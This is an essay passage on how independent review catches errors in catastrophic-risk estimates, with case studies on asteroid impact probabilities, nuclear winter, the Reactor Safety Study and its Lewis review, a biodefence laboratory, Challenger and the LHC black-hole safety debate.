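Even with so much in common, the systems often disagree. Fenucci and colleagues compared Aegis with Sentry on asteroids that at least one of the two systems gave more than a one-in-1,000 chance of impact. The two probabilities were within a factor of about three of each other in 55 to 61% of cases, depending on which system's most likely impact the comparison started from, and within a factor of ten in 83%. The largest differences in this group were for asteroids less than about 20 metres across, often with few or poor observations.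 For one of them, 2023 VD3, Aegis gave a probability of 0.26% and Sentry gave 0.014%.

The asteroid 2023 DZ2, which was large enough to devastate a city, shows how the centres investigate a difference. On 16 March 2023, with 31 observations, they published these chances of an impact in 2027:

| Calculation | Chance of impact |
| --- | --- |
| Aegis (ESA) | 7 in a million |
| Clomon-2 (Pisa) | 16 in a million |
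| Sentry (JPL) | 130 in a million |
| Later check by ESA with 300,000 simulated orbits | 50 in a million |

Fenucci and colleagues attribute the gap between the Aegis and Pisa figures to a choice of coordinates. But when they reran Aegis with Pisa's coordinates, its figure rose only to 8 in a million, closing about a tenth of the gap. They think the larger gap with Sentry's figure was probably due to the great uncertainty in the orbit at that stage. A day later, 25 more observations cut that uncertainty by a factor of more than a hundred, and all three systems gave about one in 1,000. The new data thus did more to bring the figures together than the search for the cause of the difference. Further observations soon ruled out the threat.

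### A probability that rose and fell

The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered by a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, prompted the most serious warning in two decades. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that all three systems identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032 right after the discovery was announced. The asteroid is 40 to 90 metres across, and an impact could have caused severe local damage. The table combines figures from the centres and from CBS News.

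| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in 2032 |
| --- | --- |
| 21 January | about 0.5% |
| 27 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 2.8% (ESA), about 3.1% (NASA) |
| 19 February | 1.5% (NASA) |
| 25 February | 0.001% (ESA) |

On 8 March the centres formally excluded the impact. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall in the probability as expected, and simplified arithmetic shows how it can happen without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day are spread evenly along a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth lies on that line. The Earth's diameter of 12,700 kilometres covers 1.3% of it. New observations shorten the line to 450,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on the line, it now covers 2.8%. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer reaches the Earth, the probability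 drops to zero.

Each of those figures was correct for the data available at the time, and the rise does not mean that the 1.3% was too low. If further observations could only have raised the probability to 2.8% or reduced it to zero, an estimate of 1.3% would imply a 46% chance of the rise. Signs of a mistake would include, for example, new observations that repeatedly fell outside the range the earlier orbit allowed.

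While the probability was rising, the centres looked for such mistakes. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, describes technical meetings on 22 and 23 January at which the centres traced their differences to how they weighted observations, which observations they rejected and how they handled timing errors. They accepted minor differences but agreed that their estimates should all cross 1%, the threshold for an official warning, at the same time. The estimates did so on 27 January.

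That agreement avoided a confusing public dispute, but it made the simultaneous crossing uninformative, because the centres had arranged it. The real test was the comparison the centres made in the meetings, before they settled their differences. Publishing each centre's first result along with the agreed one would be better practice.

Astronomers also checked the observations in several ways. Many telescopes followed the asteroid, so a bias at one of them could not dominate the calculated orbit. Micheli and colleagues describe how astronomers remeasured early images and found an even earlier one, from 25 December. In the second half of February, the largest telescopes provided the measurements that ended the alarm.

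Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. To settle the question, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. They reported the results in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026). Three subgroups measured the asteroid's position separately, using different methods to process the images and locate the background stars, and their results agreed within the stated uncertainty. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres. It was half a standard error from the position predicted by the orbit calculated the previous year, so the new measurements supported both that orbit and its stated uncertainty.

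### Nuclear winter

In the early 1980s, several scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that fires in bombed cities could send enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to darken the sky and bring freezing temperatures in summer. They named this "nuclear winter" in their 1983 study. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts that large studies by US and international agencies then moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a war between the superpowers would be catastrophic.

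This first change came partly from differences between the climate models. The 1983 study represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, while later models included winds and the heat stored in the oceans, which slows the cooling.

Teller, by then at Livermore, was the best-known opponent. According to Ross, he argued that there were too many uncertainties to know whether the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might. In 1946 he and his co-authors had dealt with uncertainty about nitrogen by assuming the worst and showing that the air still would not burn. Nobody could rule out nuclear winter this way, because under the worst-case assumptions it would be a disaster.

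Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when a group led by Alan Robock and Brian Toon calculated the effects of smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan, and of a war between the United States and Russia with their reduced arsenals. The group still found severe cooling, but several of its members had worked on the subject in the 1980s, so the new studies were only partly independent of the old ones.

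Scientists at the US weapons laboratories began studying nuclear winter again in 2017. Since 2018 a group at Los Alamos has argued, from detailed simulations of the fires, that much less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. Robock, Toon and their colleagues object mainly to the amount of fuel and the kind of fire in those simulations.

### Soot or climate?

The disagreement is easier to follow if one separates the soot from its effect on the climate. The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly

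area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of burned fuel × share of the soot that rises high enough

A climate model then calculates how much that mass of soot would change the temperature. If two groups differ by a factor of two on each of the five quantities, always in the same direction, their soot estimates differ by a factor of 32 before either runs a climate model.

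The last quantity matters because soot in the lower atmosphere falls or washes out in rain fairly quickly, while soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, stays there for years. Sunlight also warms dark smoke and makes it rise further. Whether a fire lifts its smoke into the stratosphere depends on how much fuel there is and how intensely it burns, so an assumption about fuel affects both the amount of soot and the height it reaches.

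The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, found serious gaps in knowledge about nearly all of these quantities. Fires in old cities may be poor guides to fires in modern cities, which contain different materials. Researchers know little about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, and they do not know how much soot rain would remove. The committee also criticised the war scenarios used in earlier studies. Many involved tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when it would more likely fire about half.

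According to Ross, the studies the committee reviewed largely agreed that a large mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet substantially, but conflicted over whether that much soot would get there. Climate models still give different results for how long the cooling would last and where it would be worst, but the dispute between Los Alamos and Robock's group is mostly about fires.

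Groups could confirm this by exchanging inputs. The table shows invented results for two groups, each with its own soot estimate and climate model.

| Soot estimate | Cooling in group A's climate model | Cooling in group B's climate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A: 30 million tonnes | 6°C | 5°C |
| Group B: 3 million tonnes | 1°C | 0.8°C |

The published papers would report only 6°C and 0.8°C, and readers could not tell why the figures differ. The other two results show that changing the climate model changes the figure by at most 1°C, while changing the soot estimate changes it by 4 to 5°C. More work on climate models would therefore do little to settle the dispute.

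Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, lists a study by Coupe and colleagues that simulated a war between the United States and Russia in two climate models. Such a study tests the climate part of the nuclear winter calculation, but agreement between the models cannot show that the soot estimate is right.

The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not say which group was right. It proposed four standard wars for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and recommended that US agencies support projects that run the same cases through several models. This was sensible because researchers could not yet compare the groups' results, but anyone who needs an estimate of the danger now still has to choose between the groups.

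Ross thinks institutional interests explain much of the split. University scientists mostly find severe effects, and many of them believe their work weakens the case for a nuclear first strike. The weapons laboratories mostly find milder effects and benefit from spending on weapons. He also says the laboratories do not collaborate with the university groups, which learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. Ross sides with the universities, and a calculation is not wrong just because the people who made it had a motive. But his complaint about collaboration matters whichever side is right, because groups that do not share their inputs cannot find out where their results diverge.

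### What a second group needs

A second calculation is easiest to use when it estimates the same quantity as the first. The asteroid centres all calculate the chance that a named object will hit the Earth on a named date, so a difference is obvious within hours. Nuclear winter studies have assumed different wars, so two papers can report very different cooling without contradicting each other. The committee's standard war scenarios would remove this obstacle with little effort.

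When the results differ, the groups also need to see each other's working. Marsden's error lasted hours after he released his data, but could have lasted weeks if he had withheld them for the usual month. For an asteroid, the centres can compare every observation and its weight. A nuclear winter group would have to publish its fuel maps and smoke heights as well as its final temperatures, so that others could replace one item at a time to find what causes the difference.

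Agreement among the asteroid centres is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they take their observations from one source and two of the three programs are related. Continued observation makes up for this, because a wrong orbit soon gives the wrong position for the asteroid, and any observatory with a large enough telescope can see that the asteroid is not there.

Nobody can test a prediction of nuclear winter as a whole, but some of its parts can be compared with real fires. In 2017 satellites tracked smoke from Canadian forest fires as it rose into the stratosphere, which confirmed that forest fires can send smoke that high. Reproducing that plume is a useful test for a model, and a model that fails it should not be trusted to simulate a burning city. Forests differ from cities, though, and the fuel in a city fire would still be in dispute even if a model passed.

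## What reviewers from other disciplines find

Groups that repeat a calculation usually come from the same field as the people who made it, and a mistake can persist within a field for a long time. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists put the number of human chromosomes at 48 for more than 30 years before correcting it to 46. Training also teaches people which questions are theirs to answer. An engineer who estimates how often a pump breaks down may leave out the operator who switches it off by mistake. A physicist who calculates the chance of a dangerous collision has no particular expertise in how often such calculations are wrong, or in how many expected deaths would be too many.

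Ord and colleagues thought an interdisciplinary group essential for the LHC, and their arithmetic shows why. Suppose 1,000 expected deaths is the most anyone would accept. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of catastrophe must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Particle physics alone supplies none of these numbers. The limit on deaths is a moral and political choice, and the chance of a flaw depends on how often comparable arguments have failed. If valuing future generations raises the loss from 6.5 billion lives to 65 billion, the 0.15% becomes 0.015%.

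Johnson reports that the five people CERN appointed in 2007 to assess the LHC's safety were all physicists from its own Theory Division. This created a conflict of interest and left the group with nobody whose profession was statistics, ethics or the study of error.

### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its estimate

Nuclear power provides a better-documented test of what a mixed panel can find. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely its reactors were to have a serious accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people, who took three years and spent about $4 million. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, quotes the doubts of Stephen Hanauer, an official: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

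The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. No commercial reactor of the type studied had ever had a core melt, so Rasmussen's team calculated the chance of one from the probabilities of smaller failures. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. To get the probability of an outcome, analysts multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all happen to cause it, and add those of rare failures that would each cause it alone.

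Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two pumps can then cool the core, and each fails one time in 100, so both fail together one time in 10,000. But the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000. Emergency cooling therefore fails 11 times in 10,000, and the chance of a core melt by this route is about one in 900,000 per year. An analyst who forgot the shared power supply would put the chance at one in 10 million.

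Rasmussen's team used thousands of such paths to calculate that a given reactor had a one-in-20,000 chance of melting down each year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team expected most meltdowns to harm hardly anyone. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year that any of the 100 would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteorite striking a US population centre.

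That comparison covered only people who would die soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the study predicted fewer than ten early deaths, but also 170 extra cancers a year. Most of these would occur over a few decades, for a total of several thousand. The executive summary gave figures for both early deaths and cancers, but its graphs compared only the early deaths with other hazards.

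### What the Lewis group found

After Congressman Morris Udall complained that the summary was misleading, the NRC appointed a review group in July 1977, chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The other six members included another physics professor, an environmental official, a former head of the NRC's research and a manager from the electricity industry's research institute. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it and some had taken no position.

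Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the fault-tree method sound and the study pioneering, but they were much more critical of how Rasmussen's team had handled failures that happen together. The worst example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop into the core. One rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affected all three, they would fail together once in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these figures, so it used their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times as high.

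Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an analysis by the NRC's staff, which started from a real case. At a German reactor, a batch of new relays could not trigger a shutdown because a plastic coating on all of them had not cured properly. From this one case in 659 reactor-years, the staff estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when necessary at about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's figure. The thousandfold gap between the rod assumptions therefore made much less difference to the estimate for the whole shutdown system, but the relays had all failed from the same cause, which an assumption of independence rules out.

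The panel found other statistical mistakes. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 more without widening the uncertainty, although one of the two had a safety feature that many others lacked. For earthquakes, it had calculated the chance that two safety systems would fail together but had neglected the number of possible pairs. Ten systems, for example, form 45 pairs. The study also contradicted itself by stating that radioactive groundwater from a melted core would leave a small river well within the limit for drinking water, when by its own numbers the contamination would be ten times the limit.

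One mistake made reactors look more dangerous. The team had sorted possible releases of radioactivity by size, then, without justification, added to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours. Lewis and colleagues remarked that this "smoothing" would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimated risk, which suggests that the critics were also checking some errors more closely than others.

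Medical assumptions mattered as much as engineering ones. The study assumed that victims would get careful hospital treatment, so that half of those exposed to 510 rads of radiation would survive. With minimal treatment, half would die at 340 rads, and there would be about three times as many early deaths. Nobody had shown that the country could organise so much treatment. The cancer estimate depended on whether radiation adds a fixed number of cases or multiplies the existing rate, which rises with age. The study assumed a fixed number. If radiation instead multiplied the rate of all cancers for the rest of people's lives, there would be four times as many cases. Physicians and geneticists had advised Rasmussen's team, but Lewis and colleagues thought that the people who made these estimates did not represent the full range of expert opinion and had therefore understated the uncertainty.

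### Too high or too low?

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the one-in-20,000 estimate was too high or too low. The study had given too little weight to shared causes of failure and might have missed some accidents, which would make the estimate too low. But it had also used cautious assumptions from nuclear regulation and given operators little credit for improvising, which would make it too high. The panel was certain only that the uncertainty was larger than the study's factor of five. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

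Greater uncertainty raises the expected risk even if the median stays the same, because an extra chance that the risk is 20 times higher adds far more to the average than an equal chance that it is 20 times lower takes away. The study mostly used log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and described them by their medians, but anyone who multiplies the probability of an accident by the number of deaths needs the average. If the median is one in 20,000 and the true value has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of five of it, the average probability is about one in 12,000. If the factor is 20, the average is about one in 3,800.

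The nuclear industry accepted that the study had understated its uncertainty, but thought its risk estimate was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. EPRI also said that the Lewis panel had found little that EPRI's own 1975 reviews had missed. EPRI had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since the panel spent a year hearing testimony from people who had already studied the report. One company's reviewers had counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. Much of the panel's value therefore lay in deciding which complaints were right, and in having enough standing that the NRC could not ignore its conclusions.

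### The regulator's response and Three Mile Island

In 1975 the NRC's chairman called the study "soundly based and impressive". On 18 January 1979 a later chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement of the commission's new position. The commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported the method for uses such as comparing the importance of different accidents. The NRC also ordered its staff to send the Lewis report to every known recipient of the study, attach it to all future copies and find out which past decisions had relied on the discredited figures. Brookhaven, by contrast, was still directing readers to the uncorrected version of its collider report three years after the revision.

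Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The accident supported the panel's view that the study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its overall risk estimate.

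The panel had been less perceptive about the operators. It had warned that they might make an accident much worse, but thought the study had quite likely underestimated how much they would help.

One accident was not enough to show whether the headline estimate was wrong. If the chance of a melt was one in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one melt in 659 reactor-years was about 3%. At the upper end of the study's range, one in 4,000, that chance was 15%.

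### From 70% to 0.11%

A dispute over a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, also involved human error and dependence between failures. The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to study dangerous animal diseases there, in the middle of cattle country. Its first risk assessment, in 2010, implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the assessment. The council's committee concluded that the risk and the costs could well be significantly higher.

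The department's revised assessment of 2012 put the chance at 0.11%. The estimated yearly risk had fallen from about one in 42 to one in 45,000. The design was more advanced by then, so some of the reduction may have been real. But a second National Research Council committee found that the department had used overly optimistic and unsupported rates of human error, underestimated how much virus could escape and mishandled the dependence between failures. The committee could not calculate a better figure, because the department had presented its methods and data too poorly for anyone to verify many of the results.

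An invented example shows how two of these faults can produce such a drop. Suppose workers do a risky task 250 times a year, and a mistake releases the virus only if two safeguards fail. Each safeguard fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.04% of cases. But a power cut or a hurried worker can make both fail at once, so suppose that when one fails, the other fails half the time. Both then fail in 1% of cases.

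| Workers' mistakes | Safeguards | Expected releases per year | Chance of a release in 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 tasks | linked | 0.025 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 tasks | independent | 0.001 | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 tasks | linked | 0.0005 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 5,000 tasks | independent | 0.00002 | 0.1% |

The laboratory and its equipment are the same in every row. Changing either assumption alone still leaves a risk of a few percent, but changing both makes the risk look negligible. An engineer who knows the filters and doors well could miss this. A psychologist who studies human error would ask where the 1 in 5,000 figure came from, and a statistician would ask why the safeguards should fail independently.

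### An outsider at NASA

Richard Feynman, a theoretical physicist, asked where such numbers came from while serving on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman also cited a safety officer's count, in which about 1 in 25 earlier rockets had failed.

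*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 earlier successes gave almost no help in choosing between the engineers' and managers' estimates, because even at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 straight successes is 79%. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers', so the accident favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of about 900. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

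Feynman also criticized how NASA officials used the term "safety factor". Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the booster rockets to a depth of a third of their radius, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because something has already gone wrong that nobody understands. He needed no expertise in rockets to make this point. But the better estimate had come from engineers inside NASA. Feynman asked them for it and published their answer.

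### What specialists find better

Some errors are nearly impossible for outsiders to find. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. According to Johnson, two teams of theorists overturned this claim in 2001 by showing that the LHC could make one under certain assumptions. A statistician or philosopher could have warned that the physicists' assurance might be wrong, but could not have found the reason.

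Specialists are also better at recognising when a formula does not fit a machine. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama knocked out several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The last four pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours. Rasmussen's team treated the time of this failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. But the valves ran on compressed air, and frequent use had exhausted their shared supply. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to giving a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

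Specialists can also miss basic errors in their own field. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built it, admitted that the designers and four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces".

Outsiders also make elementary mistakes, and even the Lewis group made one about probability. To explain the value of backup systems, it imagined an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in 100. It claimed that the first two would occur some 10,000 times before the chance of the accident reached even 1%. On its own figures, the chance reaches 1% the first time those two coincide, because only the third failure is then needed. The mistake affected none of the group's conclusions, but a hostile reader could have used it to dismiss them.

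A mixed review also takes time. Lewis expected to finish about six months after the group's first meeting, but the report appeared 14 months after the group was appointed, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement more than three years after publishing the study. The study itself caused much of the delay. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to go from one appendix to another. This is hardest on outsiders, who cannot fill in a missing step from experience. Starting earlier helps, and for the study's successor the NRC set up a special review committee in June 1989, while the report was still a draft.

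It is harder to keep reviewers from deferring to specialists. Nobody in the Lewis group was an expert on human error, so it consulted several experts. They seemed to agree that the study's estimates were well done, and the panel reported this but admitted that nobody had reviewed the subject in depth. It also accepted the 510-rad figure after talking to experts whose own values ranged from 400 to 600. On such points, a panel of seven adds little to the opinions of the specialists it consults, but its members can still ask what evidence supports those opinions and how much the specialists disagree, as the Lewis group did for radiation.

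Letting members disagree in print also helps. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, wrote in a footnote that he doubted the method could ever justify high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown. His colleagues did not adopt this view, but when the NRC issued guidance on using the study in January 1979, it told its staff to mention the same difficulty whenever they compared nuclear power with other risks.

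## What public criticism finds and what it costs

The NRC appointed the people who reviewed Rasmussen's study. Wagner and Kent could find a gap in the collider reports without anyone's appointment or permission because both reports were public.

Publication helps partly by adding readers. If each careful reader independently has a 2% chance of noticing a particular error, ten readers have an 18% chance of catching it and 100 have an 87% chance. But only people who work through the argument count, and there may be few of them. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, suggests that hardly anyone has both the training and the incentive to test Giddings and Mangano's 2008 study of black holes at the LHC. If so, a lack of objections is weak evidence that the study is sound.

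New readers also bring different assumptions. Physicists who wrote about black holes at colliders assumed the black holes would evaporate at once. In 2001 two of these physicists suggested using a collider to test the theory of evaporation. As Ord and colleagues recount, critics then asked whether a safety argument could assume an effect that still needed testing. CERN's 2003 safety report assumed evaporation. In 2004 Bill Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned it, and in 2008 CERN based its case on the survival of stars instead.

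Some mistakes are visible to anyone who reads the documents side by side. *The Black Hole Case* compares Giddings and Mangano's study with two CERN documents that relied on it:

| Document | Objects whose survival it cites | Conclusion about black holes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giddings and Mangano's study | White dwarfs and neutron stars | "no risk of any significance whatsoever" |
| CERN safety group's report | The Earth as well | "no conceivable danger" |
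| CERN Scientific Policy Committee's review | The Sun as well | excludes "any possibility" of danger |

The conclusion became stronger although the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano had specifically said they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes made by cosmic rays. Johnson makes a similar slip forty pages after this comparison, when he writes that Giddings and Mangano found "no conceivable risk", which is close to the safety group's wording and stronger than Giddings and Mangano's own.

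### Candour and secrecy

Calogero thought that fear of alarming the public had influenced the collider reports. He also criticised the journal *Nature*, which had rejected Dar and colleagues' paper because the topic was not of enough general interest. On 9 December 1999, a week before the paper appeared elsewhere, *Nature* published a comment on the same topic by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson. They repeated Brookhaven's argument from the survival of the Moon without mentioning that Dar and colleagues had found a flaw in it. Calogero thought this looked like an attempt to manage public opinion.

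Calogero understood why scientists are tempted to do this. Only a flat denial will calm people who fear the end of the world, and careful scientists avoid flat denials. He would let a laboratory's publicity staff play down dangers a little, but he wanted the scientific analysis to be free of this. Even the best scientists can be badly wrong, as Ernest Rutherford was when he dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and Calogero thought open debate was the only protection against such mistakes.

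Johnson reports that CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said officials were under instruction to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, the CERN theorist John Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. CERN's worry was legitimate, since people do mistake an upper limit for an estimate. But if officials always say the risk is zero, nobody can tell from their answer how good the evidence is.

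Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, agrees that public reports are under this pressure but reaches the opposite conclusion to Calogero's. He thinks LA-602, the secret Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, was a more honest inquiry than Brookhaven's public review, because the scientists who wrote it could admit that some possibility of disaster remained. He argues that scientists who admit this in public risk their funding. He concludes that an honest assessment requires a classified project and a report that scientists write for each other and that stays secret for 50 years.

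Yudkowsky is probably right about the pressure, but the two reports differ in more than secrecy. LA-602 was finished a year after the first nuclear test, and its authors worked for a weapons programme that was unlikely to lose its funding over a sentence of doubt. Secrecy also doesn't make a review thorough. In the 1970s some physicists wondered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, might create a dense form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. A committee met in private and produced a one-page report in May 1979, some five years after the first experiments with light nuclei. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, the report never circulated widely, and the laboratory director's office later searched for a copy and found none. Outsiders therefore had no chance to check the committee's conclusion, though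 it may well have been right.

Secrecy also leaves open who should decide whether to accept the risk. If the public cannot see the assessment, a committee has to decide for everyone, and its members may want the project to go ahead as much as people who write public reports do.

### Plaga's black hole

Claims of danger need criticism too. In August 2008, weeks before the LHC was due to start, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (Plaga, 2008) argued that Giddings and Mangano had not excluded every disaster. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist in the German civil service, wrote the paper as a private individual.

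Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. Plaga considered a case in between, using a model by physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a small black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it grows. In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about one kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation then holds back the surrounding matter, so it absorbs only as much as it radiates. The black hole gives off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb every second. The same black hole would have almost no effect on a white dwarf, so the survival of white dwarfs would not rule it out.

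Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied to Plaga within 19 days, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. The larger a black hole's radius, the less it radiates. For the radius Plaga had assumed, about 10⁻⁵ centimetres, they calculated a power of a ten-millionth of a watt, about 10²³ times smaller than his figure. They traced the difference to his use of a formula that gives power in terms of mass and is valid only if mass and radius are related as they are without extra dimensions. For the masses Plaga considered, that relation gives a radius of 10⁻²⁰ centimetres or less, so he had in effect combined the radius of one kind of black hole with the power of another. His scenario was also supposed to involve unusually weak radiation, but his figure made it 10²³ times stronger than normal.

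Plaga denied making this mistake in an appendix he added to his paper. He wrote that he had calculated the power with Casadio and Harms's formula and had used the ordinary formula only to set its overall scale. But Giddings and Mangano's objection was about the scale, so his answer does not seem to address it. Casadio and Harms had set the scale in a similar way in a published paper, so the problem may have come from their paper.

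The exchange narrowed the dispute to particular formulas and a measurable length. In 2009 Casadio, Harms and a colleague argued that black holes in their model would not grow catastrophically. Plaga replied that this depended on the length over which the extra dimension is curved. By one of their formulas, growth becomes catastrophic above about 15 micrometres, and experiments had excluded only lengths above 44 micrometres. Another formula they considered possible would make growth catastrophic at any reasonable length. However, if Giddings and Mangano are right about the scale, the radiation in Plaga's scenario is harmless.

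Plaga's reply contains an arithmetic error that any reader can find. He says that a black hole's lifetime of 0.3 seconds is 50 times as long as the 0.6 milliseconds it needs to start growing fast. The correct figure is 500 times, so he understates his own case.

Plaga's second objection did not depend on the disputed formula. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that every black hole has at least three times the Planck mass, the mass at which known theories of gravity stop being reliable. Plaga thought this reasonable for research but not for a safety argument, because the collider might make lighter black holes whose behaviour nobody can predict. If these could pass through a white dwarf without stopping, the star's survival would be no evidence that they are harmless. Giddings and Mangano did not mention this objection in their reply, and in 2017 Johnson still said that they had answered only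 some of Plaga's arguments.

Plaga suggested that CERN raise the LHC's collision energy by factors of about two, look for signs of danger before each increase, and stop at once if a long-lived black hole appeared. CERN had planned to begin at more than five times the previous record. After an engineering failure damaged the machine in September 2008, it decided to begin at half the design energy, or 3.5 times the record, and it reached 13 of the planned 14 trillion electronvolts only in 2015. The failure thus brought about part of what Plaga had proposed, but it also caused a long delay.

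### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC also went to court. *The Black Hole Case* describes four attempts:

| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss courts | An order against CERN | Dismissed, because CERN has immunity by treaty |
| German courts | An order that Germany use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation | Unsuccessful; an appeal to the constitutional court was pending in early 2009 |
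| European Court of Human Rights | Emergency measures to halt the start | Refused in a short email without reasons |
| US federal court in Hawaii | An environmental impact statement from the US government, which had helped to fund the machine | Dismissed, because the US role was too small |

Wagner was one of the two plaintiffs in Hawaii. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", and she did not ridicule the case. But neither she nor any other court ruled on whether the collider was safe.

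Ellis told colleagues at CERN that the best answer to the critics was to get the machine working. *The Black Hole Case* objects that this would prove little about the slower scenarios. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a stable black hole in a world with one extra dimension might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth, so a few years of uneventful running would not rule one out.

### Johnson's proposal for the courts

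Johnson wanted a court to be able to decide such a case without judging the physics. He cites a 1946 precedent from Kentucky, in which a federal appeals court stopped a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up the ground beneath a railway. The judges accepted that a derailment was unlikely, but they would not gamble with lives.

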